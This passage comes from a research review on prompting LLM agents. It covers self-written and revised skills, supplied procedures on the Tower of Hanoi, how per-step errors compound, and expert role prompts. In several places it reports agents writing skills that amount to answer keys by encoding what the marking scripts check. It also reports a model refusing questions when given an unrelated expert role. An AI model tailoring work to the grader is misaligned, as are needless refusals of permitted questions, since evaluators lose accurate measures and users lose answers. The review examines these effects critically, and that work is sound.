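| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Each model had the same knowledge with and without its own skill, so missing knowledge can't explain a fall of 8.1 to 11.5 points. It could at most explain why the scores did not rise.

To find other explanations, the researchers audited a dozen runs, chosen mainly because results differed widely between conditions. Ten of the twelve runs described for GPT-5.5 and Gemini show no sign that the agent opened or even noticed the skill. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not how a pass rate could fall by 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most one point of the fall for GPT-5.5 and three for Gemini. Either the skills did more harm in runs outside the audit, or those runs differed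 from the baseline in some other way.

Claude sometimes worked on writing the skill instead of completing the task. In one case, it had to export a three-dimensional scene to a standard file format. While preparing the skill, it produced a correct export but saved it only in a temporary folder, because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before Claude finished writing the skill and was scored as a failure, although Claude passed the same task without a skill.

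Some self-written skills contained bad advice. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object, and the skill stated as fact that the scan used millimetres. Both attempts that followed it got the mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill contained a warning against this assumption. But ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the marking script to accept the millimetre reading as well. The scan was evidently open to both readings, and the expert's skill had given agents the one that the script accepted at the time.

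The clearest success of a self-written skill was also misleading. Claude wrote the skill with access to the environment where it would later do the task, and listed the specific page elements that the marking script checked. The skill amounted to an answer key, so the result is little evidence of whether writing down a general procedure helps.

In 97.7% of runs in the financial study, agents opened the skill documents they had written, but the average score rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.1). The agents had to write, reread and apply these documents within the same 12 turns, and the median amount of text they processed doubled to about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

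Bek and colleagues then ran a smaller follow-up with four models, without cutting documents off at a length limit. Self-written skills now raised scores by 3.9 points (interval 1.5 to 6.4), and comparable human-written documents raised them by 6.6 points more. If the two comparisons cover the same cases, the models' own documents produced more than a third of the gain that the human ones did. Outside knowledge can't explain that part of the gain, though the extra effort of writing might. The remaining difference could come from outside knowledge, clearer writing, or knowing what the scorer accepts.

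Giving the writer a source does not solve the problem. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write skills from code and long documents, using five methods, and then had one fixed model use those skills on 187 tasks. On tasks based on code, the pass rate within three attempts was 13.8% without skills, and the five methods' averages ranged from 10.8% to 14.4%. On tasks based on documents, it was 23.4% without skills and ranged from 21.4% to 25.0% with them.

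The researchers had removed tasks that a strong model could often solve from memory, so outside information should have helped. They had also checked that each task could be passed with a reference skill, which they had revised using feedback from the tests. Useful instructions therefore existed, but the models rarely managed to write them without feedback.

### Instructions improved with feedback

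In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its skills repeatedly after seeing how they performed. They tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-6 Luna in Codex throughout. The model passed 45.5% of the time with no skill, 42.9% with skills it wrote in one go, 56.4% with skills written by human experts, and 60.7% with the revised skills. The agent that revised the skills also ran on GPT-6 Luna, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger model.

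However, the agent had a great deal of feedback. Its initial instructions were to read the records of earlier attempts, the tests for the training tasks and, where useful, their reference solutions. In one example, which again involved exporting a three-dimensional scene, the starting skill contained only generic advice and failed every test attempt. During training, all 60 individual parts passed, but a file that combined several parts failed. The agent compared its output with the program that had generated the correct answer and found that it had broken two rules, one about each part's group and one about its position. It wrote both rules into the skill, added a script that followed them, and then passed all five test attempts.

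In that example the agent took the decisive rules from an answer key, so its success does not show that it already knew them. The similarity between the training and test tasks matters a lot here, because if they share the same checks, a skill can carry the expected answer from one to the other. The comparison with human experts is also uneven, because SkillsBench required the experts to write general advice without tailoring it to the test.

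Human skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance. The revised skills did better in software engineering, at 65.7% against 47.1%, and far better in mathematics, at 92.0% against 40.0%, though mathematics had only five tasks. One possible explanation is that the experts' advantage came from specialised knowledge, while the optimizer's came from learning from its mistakes.

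The model never passed 19 of the tasks when given either no skill or one written by a human expert. With the revised skills, it passed them 30.5% of the time. A tester who had tried only the first two conditions might well have concluded that the model couldn't do these tasks.

Liu and colleagues tried a similar method without access to the marking script. Their agent searched for skills, attempted the task, judged its own work and rewrote the skills before starting again. When the collection it searched included the original expert skills, rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without them, the rate stayed about the same (38.4% before, 37.9% after). Rewriting seems to have made good advice easier to use, but not to have replaced it when it was missing.

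### When rules do little or do harm

Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs per condition, so chance may account for some of these cases. In the runs Li and colleagues examined, some skills led agents to use a needlessly heavy method or to abandon a simpler one that worked better. Others required a tool that the agents could not debug.

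Longer instructions also seemed to help less. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but those with four or more gained only 10.1. When the researchers grouped the tasks by the length of the written instructions, the two groups with the shortest text gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, and the group with the longest gained 0.7.

This is weak evidence that models can't cope with too many instructions. The groups contain different tasks, and experts may write more about tasks that are harder to explain. The group with the longest instructions has only five tasks. The setup also dropped the oldest parts of a conversation once it passed 8,000 tokens, so long instructions may have pushed other useful text out of the model's input. A proper test would give the same agent short and long versions of the same advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they also lack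 a placebo prompt, and suggest adding irrelevant text of equal length in future work.

The financial study gives better evidence of crowding, because agents with tools did worse on the same tasks when they also had documents. But that result may not hold for an agent with more turns.

Generic rules that seem harmless can help with one task and hurt another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added a set of them to the prompts of two small models. One task was to extract details such as contact information into a strict data format, and another was to answer questions from a supplied text with citations. With the rules, Qwen 2.5 rose from 4 to 22 correct out of 30 on extraction but fell from 26 to 9 on answers with citations. Llama 3 rose slightly on both, from 0 to 2 and from 19 to 22.

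The low starting scores on extraction are weak evidence of whether the models could find the details, because the models often wrapped the data in explanations or formatting marks, which the test did not allow. The rules seem mainly to have corrected the form of the answers.

Commey also tried guidance that explicitly preserved each task's own requirements. Qwen scored 21 on answers with citations under this guidance, up from 9 with the generic rules. Conflict between the rules and the task therefore probably explains a good part of the damage, although the new guidance also sat in a different part of the prompt. The models were small and old, and each case ran only once, so a difference of a few answers means little.

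Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, found that advice on chart design had a similarly mixed effect. They asked models to write code for 25 charts of Dutch official statistics. For OpenAI's o1, they also tried a prompt with design principles, a list of common mistakes and a checklist. With this prompt, o1's score for visual quality rose from 7.50 to 7.80 out of 10, while its score for using the right data fell from 7.37 to 7.03. The scores come from yes-or-no checks on each chart, and o1 passed six more of 200 visual checks, six fewer of 175 data checks and one fewer of 175 code checks.

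The researchers describe the visual improvement as marked, but six checks in 200 is a small change, and the losses elsewhere cancel it out. Claude 3.7, which could run its code, look at the chart and make corrections, did much better. It scored 8.90 for visual quality and 9.43 for data, and adding the design advice raised only the visual score, to 9.05. The researchers did not test Claude 3.7 without these corrections, so the experiment can't show how much of its lead came from them rather than from the model.

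### Spelling out the steps

Researchers can test whether a request was too vague by telling the model how to proceed without adding facts about the subject. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) did this with simulated chemistry experiments in *Beyond Accuracy*. An agent had to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms explained how a catalyst turned one substance into another. In each of five rounds, it chose the starting concentrations, then received simulated measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fitted them.

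The default prompt gave only general aims, such as keeping plausible hypotheses in view and choosing informative experiments. Two language models graded the agents' written reasoning on four steps: updating beliefs from the evidence, identifying how the remaining hypotheses differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting the outcome under each one. Weaker agents often did well on the first two steps but less well on design and prediction.

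In one case, an agent correctly saw that two mechanisms differed in whether catalyst activation was reversible. It then proposed adding some of the product, which does not directly test that difference, and made only vague predictions. This looks like an application failure, since the agent could state the relevant distinction but didn't turn it into a useful experiment.

Kuroki and colleagues then wrote the four steps into the prompt and compared nine models with and without them. Prediction scores rose for all nine, so the low scores under the default prompt were partly due to how the prompt was written. Design scores changed less and did not always improve. The rate of identifying the right mechanism changed by −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero for every model.

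Those intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Still, the result shows that scoring only the written reasoning can mislead. By that measure, the longer prompt improved every model's predictions, but no model became demonstrably better at finding the mechanism.

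## When the method is supplied and the model still fails

In 2025, researchers argued over whether a model that fails even when given the method, as in the chemistry result, is incapable of the task. The argument began after a group at Apple tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

### The puzzle and Apple's experiment

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The textbook *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) explains that a player may only move the top disk from one peg to another, and never onto a smaller disk. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg.

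The largest disk can't reach the third peg until all the others are out of the way on the middle one. The player must therefore move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then:

T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the same short procedure works for any number of disks.

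In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to list every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it a failure. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each size.

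Claude solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. As the models approached this point, they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

The researchers then tried a form of rule injection. They added the procedure described above to the prompt as pseudocode, a program written partly in ordinary language, and told the model it could use this as a scratchpad. Performance didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They got a similar result with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers in a single row must swap sides by sliding and jumping.

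### From the result to a limit on reasoning

The argument that this reveals a limit on reasoning has five parts:

1. The prompt contained a complete and correct method.
2. Following a method takes less work than inventing one, so a model that failed for lack of a method should improve when it receives one.
3. The models did not improve.
4. Their difficulty therefore lay at least partly in carrying out the steps.
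5. Carrying out steps reliably is part of reasoning, so the models' reasoning is limited.

The Hanoi pseudocode was complete and correct, but the pseudocode for Checker Jumping only described trying each possible move and going back when stuck. A model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution, so this test could not separate finding a method from carrying one out.

If the models had already memorised the Tower of Hanoi procedure, repeating it in the prompt would add no information, so we shouldn't expect it to help. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle on which a supplied method ought to help. But they also think it likely that standard solutions to all their puzzles were in the models' training data, which weakens their answer.

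Even if the objection is right, the difficulty still lay in carrying out the steps. Inferring a limit on reasoning from that difficulty is the weaker part of the argument, because it assumes that the answer's length, its format and the all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the failures. Critics challenged that assumption within days.

### Asking for a program instead of a list

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the full list would have taken about 328,000 tokens, roughly five times the 64,000 that Apple had allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models.

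This is good evidence that the models had the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out, because a computer does that when it runs the program. The program is also a standard exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to work through it.

The comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, has several faults. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics and reported no success rates. An earlier version also assumed that a model had to rewrite the entire list of moves at every step, so it would have reached the token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse began. Lawsen later withdrew that assumption and corrected an error in the number of tokens per move. On the corrected figures, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks and the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550, so the collapse came well before the limit.

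Lawsen suggests that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but it fits Apple's data poorly. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50, and a decision to stop would not explain a wrong move.

Lawsen was clearly right about another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs can't do this in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models as failing when the puzzle had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks in a revised version. They noted that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onward, although three pairs need only 11 moves.

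### Splitting the task into parts

A month later, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials for each setting. To keep the answers short, they asked for a fixed number of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached.

The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. This confirmed Apple's finding with a different model and showed that the length of a single answer could not fully explain the failures. When two models took turns, they did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

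The River Crossing results contradicted Apple's, and the number of pairs turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. On solvable puzzles, the model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the Hanoi failures partly to "cognition limitations". But splitting the task into parts does not reduce the total number of moves. The model still had to make at least 255 legal moves in a row, and nothing in the procedure corrected its mistakes. A small chance of error on each move could be enough to cause these failures.

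### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of getting t moves right in a row is pᵗ. If p is 0.99, its chance of completing 100 moves is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table applies the same formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
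|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle drops from 73% to 8% when the puzzle grows from five disks to eight. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of genuine reasoning. Yet the paper also applies the formula above to the Tower of Hanoi, and the formula predicts an abrupt fall even when the error rate per move is small and constant.

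Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, the task length H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model complete a task about ten times as long. They argue that the models Apple tested knew the right plan, since the models followed it correctly for many moves, but made errors in carrying it out.

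A task designed to measure execution alone required no outside knowledge and no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. When models answered directly, without any working, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was still correct after 15 turns less than half the time.

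However, the error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A model's own mistakes evidently make further mistakes more likely. This effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their working before answering.

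Writing out their working also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most real work, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a programming or design task the same models could complete. But they show that a model can fail because a task is long, even when it has all the knowledge and instructions it needs.

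In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the same idea on the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's pseudocode is awkward to follow because the model must repeatedly interrupt one part of the task to do another, then remember where to resume. Raju and Netrapalli supplied a more direct rule, which uses the move's number in binary to identify which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would not help.

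Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves of the ten-disk puzzle. They found that pᵗ fits such results poorly, and suggest that errors within one answer are related. In their account, small inaccuracies build up inside the model until they are large enough to cause a wrong choice. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c is:

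a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

This curve stays close to 1 for short tasks and then falls quickly. The general formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit supports their explanation only moderately, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline.

They also found that a supplied procedure did help in one case, long multiplication. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each number as a polynomial, which labeled every digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. Both models could presumably multiply already, so the procedure probably helped by making the digits easier to track.

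### A million moves without an error

If rare slips cause the failures, a system that catches them should solve much larger puzzles. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this with 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. In each request, they gave it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position.

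For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

The effect of voting is easy to calculate if there is only one competing wrong answer and the votes are independent. When the system waits for a lead of k votes, the chance that it picks the right move is:

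1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, it picks a wrong move about once in a billion. Its chance of completing all 20 disks is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. Real votes are not fully independent, and one difficult move took 18 rounds to settle.

The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, so larger puzzles evidently did not contain harder moves. But the model succeeded with help from an outside program, which passed the position from one request to the next and counted the votes. A model that writes one long list must manage those parts of the job alone. Every request also contained the strategy, so the successful run does not show how much the strategy contributed.

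*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied a direct strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, replacing the trial-and-error search in Apple's prompt, and found that asking for one move at a time was generally more reliable than asking for the full solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. Most of these errors were wrong choices of move, even though the strategy was in the prompt. They are closer to application failures than to execution failures, although *LEAD* groups both under execution. The same approach works less well on Checker Jumping.

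In Checker Jumping, o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. It typically left out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share, and with voting alone o4-mini never solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side. The researchers then had it predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. With these changes, it succeeded in 76% of runs.

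How well models do on the Tower of Hanoi depends heavily on the form of the test. A small model from 2025 solved 20 disks one move at a time, with voting. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues still reported sharp drops in accuracy across nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, when models had to give complete solutions. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results don't show at what puzzle size a current model would fail.

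Apple's test with the pseudocode shows only that telling those models the method was not enough to make them write out hundreds of correct moves in one answer. They could write the method as a program, so the failure is not evidence that they didn't know it. Whether unreliable execution counts as a limit on reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. In practice, unreliable execution is a reason to shorten the steps and check them rather than explain the method again.

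Accumulated error is a much less likely explanation for the missing Patient class in the hospital diagrams. A billing system has only a handful of classes, so small errors have little chance to build up. The models also failed at abstraction consistently, even with the rules, which resembles the recurring mistakes in Checker Jumping more than the occasional slips in the Tower of Hanoi. Rerunning the prompt and taking a vote would probably not correct this failure.

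## What happens when the model is told to act as an expert

Telling a model to act as a "senior software architect" gives it no design principles, so if the role improves its diagrams, the model could presumably already draw the better ones. A role therefore seems a cleaner control than an injected rule, and it takes only one sentence to add. Role prompts are also common practice. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Playing Pretend* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all include them in their guidance for developers.

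### How a role could change the work

A language model predicts text from the text that precedes it. In its training data, passages introduced as a physicist's work probably contained better physics than anonymous forum posts, so mentioning a physicist in the prompt may lead the model to produce better physics. Basil and colleagues describe this as the usual reasoning behind role prompts. If it is right, a model told to act as a physicist should do better on physics questions than one told to act as an economist or a poet, and one told to act as a toddler should do worse than one given no role. The benefit should also appear on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick an answer.

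A role may instead help by making the model write more before it answers. A model told to act as a teacher may explain its steps, and models often do better when they write out intermediate steps than when they answer at once. If this is why roles help, almost any role that makes the model write at length should help, mainly on tasks where the model would otherwise skip those steps. A plain request to think step by step should help about as much.

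The role can also change the form of the answer, such as its layout, tone and degree of caution. Scores should then rise when a judge rewards an expert manner or a scoring script reads the new layout more easily, but stay level when the scoring ignores layout. The role would have brought out stored expertise only if it worked through its association with expert text.

### Roles as a trigger for step-by-step reasoning

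Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran an early, often-cited test in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT and 12 sets of reasoning questions. They gave the model a role, such as an excellent math teacher, collected several replies and picked the one most in character. They then put the role and that reply before every question.

Accuracy rose on 10 of the 12 sets and barely changed on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers each, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that required joining the last letters of several words.

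Kong and colleagues concluded that a role triggers step-by-step reasoning, and their figures support this well. On three of the twelve sets, ChatGPT showed little or no working by default. The role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on those three and about 3 points on the other nine. Adding only "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by 36 points on the same three but had no average effect on the other nine, so the role's small gain there needs some other explanation.

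Expertise explains little of the gain from role-play. The model scored 59.8% on AQuA as either a police officer or a farmer, one fewer correct answer than it got as a mathematician. As a math teacher, it answered nine or ten more of the 254 questions correctly than in those three roles. It did worst as a careless student and as a beginner at mathematics, but both roles were explicitly described as making mistakes. In another task, the model had to work out whether a coin ended up heads. Giving it the role of the coin raised accuracy from 55.2% to 89.4%, although it had no writing by coins to learn from.

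Kong and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts alone could account for the gains. On the last-letter task, accuracy was 60.8% when the prompt assigned the role without a reply. Adding a reply in character raised it to 84.2%, while adding bland replies of similar or greater length raised it to between 69.4% and 75.6%. They infer that immersion in the role matters more than length. But the bland replies contained nothing about the role and still raised accuracy by up to 15 points, compared with 23 for the reply in character, which also restated the task.

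### Expert roles on factual questions

Newer models usually show their working without being asked, so a role prompt has less to trigger. Basil and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt, so their averages depend much less on luck than the results of a single run.

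On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from expert roles. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained from all five, including 8.9 points as an engineering expert (interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash's only significant gain, of almost ten points, came on the science questions when it was told to act as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". With dozens of comparisons, an occasional result like that is unsurprising.

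Roles that implied ignorance had more effect. OpenAI's o4-mini did worse on the science questions when told to act as a layperson, a young child or a toddler. The models were therefore not ignoring their roles, and the expert roles probably failed to help because the models already answered about as well as they could. Even the baseline prompt gave every model a flattering role by telling it that it was "a very intelligent assistant".

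When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to act as an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question. The refusals typically cited a lack of expertise. If a tester marked them as wrong answers, the model's score would drop sharply even though its knowledge had not changed.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, covered more ground, with nine open models and 27 tasks. They define the expertise advantage of a role on a task as:

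Expertise advantage = M(expert role) − M(no role)

Here M measures how many of the model's answers are correct. The test requires only that the expert role not significantly lower M, on the grounds that a good model should show its competence by default. The models passed on 78% to 100% of tasks, including those where the role made no significant difference. Llama 3.1 70B never did significantly worse with experts tailored to each question, but with moderately specialised experts it improved on only 37% of the tasks.

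Matching the role to the subject hardly mattered. Each step closer, from an unrelated field to a related one to the field itself, added 0.2 points on average. More specialised titles helped somewhat more, adding 0.8 points per step, but another model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote those titles after reading each question. A title like "expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the mathematics the question requires, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's category names helped students search their memories. Such a title is a cue, and possibly outside help as well, so the gain may not come from the role.

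Irrelevant details could matter far more, with a name or a favourite colour lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each task by the worst-performing of 12 names or six colours, so the typical effect was smaller. On 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, even the worst name or colour beat the default prompt. A favourite colour gives the model no expertise, so a few extra words must sometimes help by themselves.

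### A loss in recall and a gain in manner

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that roles made factual recall worse. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a one-line role and 66.3% with a role description of about 150 tokens.

Hu and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, so a change in the layout of written answers can't explain this fall. The model also had no room to work through the question before answering. The test therefore comes close to isolating the role's association with expert text, and a role that made the right fact easier to retrieve should have raised the score. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions and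 away from recalling facts, but they didn't test that explanation.

The size of the loss is uncertain. With roles matched to the subject, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 22.1 points across five models. The largest figure looks wrong because Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing. The role prompt for those questions described the model only as a helpful assistant, and the same description lowered its accuracy by about six points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects.

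Roles did better on tasks where the manner of the response mattered. When an AI judge marked open-ended answers out of ten, roles raised the marks in five of eight categories, including by 0.65 points for extracting information from text, but lowered the coding mark by 0.65. These are rough estimates because each category had only ten questions. With a "safety monitor" role, the model also refused 70.9% of jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 53.2%.

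The gain in refusals came from a long role description that told the model to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". The long mathematician role told it to double-check every arithmetic operation. Descriptions like these contain rules, so a tester can't credit their effects to the role alone. The sentence "You are a safety monitor" produced half of the gain in refusals by itself.

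Hu and colleagues also compared matched experts with roles chosen regardless of the question. Two of their models were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Roles from every field tended to raise these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and matched experts did no better overall than the average role. The researchers attribute the gain to the added context, which seems to have strengthened the reasoning the models had learned. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they report that a matched expert usually beat a random role in the expert's own field, but the model's overall scores were practically the same with matched experts (7.53), the average role (7.61) and no role (7.56).

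Expert roles can also change particular qualities of a model's answers while barely changing the average score. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and an AI judge scored the answers out of five on each of six qualities. The overall average was 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with the best method of choosing one. But the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01.

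Answers given in expert roles were longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. This helped slightly with requests for advice, for example about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), and hurt with requests for explanations, for example of how interest rates affect inflation (4.32 against 4.44). AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so part of the gain in depth may reflect length. The benefit also depends on the reader, because a cardiologist and a patient would weigh depth and clarity differently.

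### Gains of up to 44 points

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested 20 models on seven sets of questions in arithmetic, common sense and reading. They used eight roles, ranging from mathematician to physician, and placed the role before the question, after it, or both. The role prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, so they compared it with a default prompt and with one that added only "Let's think step by step". The role prompt beat the better of these two in about two-thirds of the combinations of model and question set.

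Gemma 3 12B produced the 44-point gain. On AQuA it scored 20.9% by default, 23.2% with the step-by-step phrase and 67.3% with a role. Guessing would give 20%. Yet by default the same model solved 86% of both a set of grade-school problems and the algebra problems in a competition set. A model that good at algebra is unlikely to score near chance just because the prompt didn't call it an expert, so the scoring script may have misread its answers.

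The script looked for a phrase such as "The answer is" and scanned the reply if it found none. Khan and colleagues summarise the procedure as taking the earliest token that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. If a reply lists the options before choosing one, that rule would record A, whatever the final answer was. In the paper's examples from AQuA, Gemma's replies end with "The final answer is" without a role and "The correct answer is" with one. The role evidently changed the wording that the script relied on to find the answer.

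The competition problems serve as a check because the researchers told the models what format to use for them. The table shows the four models that gained most on AQuA. "No role" means the better of the two comparison prompts.

| Model | AQuA, no role | AQuA, best role | Competition algebra, no role | Competition algebra, best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.2% | 67.3% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
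| GPT-4o-mini | 69.3% | 78.7% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 60.2% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 88.2% |

With a fixed format, the gains nearly vanish. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is not exact, but other results for Gemma 3 12B suggest the same fault. It scored 23.7% by default on reading questions with four options, again about what guessing would give. On elementary science questions, it fell from 85.4% by default to 32.8% with the step-by-step phrase and 51.4% with a role. A step-by-step prompt should not remove a model's knowledge of elementary science, so the script probably misread those replies too. Khan and colleagues did no error analysis that could confirm this or rule it out.

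Reporting only the best combination of role and position for each model and test also favours roles. For GPT-4.1-nano on AQuA, a physician role introduced before the question raised the score from 76.0% to 78.0%, but the other 23 combinations all did worse than the default prompt. The mathematician role never scored above 66%, and the same physician role introduced after the question scored 52.4%. On the grade-school problems, where the answers are numbers, the best combination added only 0.7 points on average across the 20 models.

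Some of the gains are harder to dismiss. An IBM Granite model with two billion parameters improved on all seven topics of the competition problems, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, even with the format fixed. GPT-4o-mini beat both comparison prompts on AQuA with 20 of the 24 combinations, so its gain doesn't depend on choosing one that happened to work.

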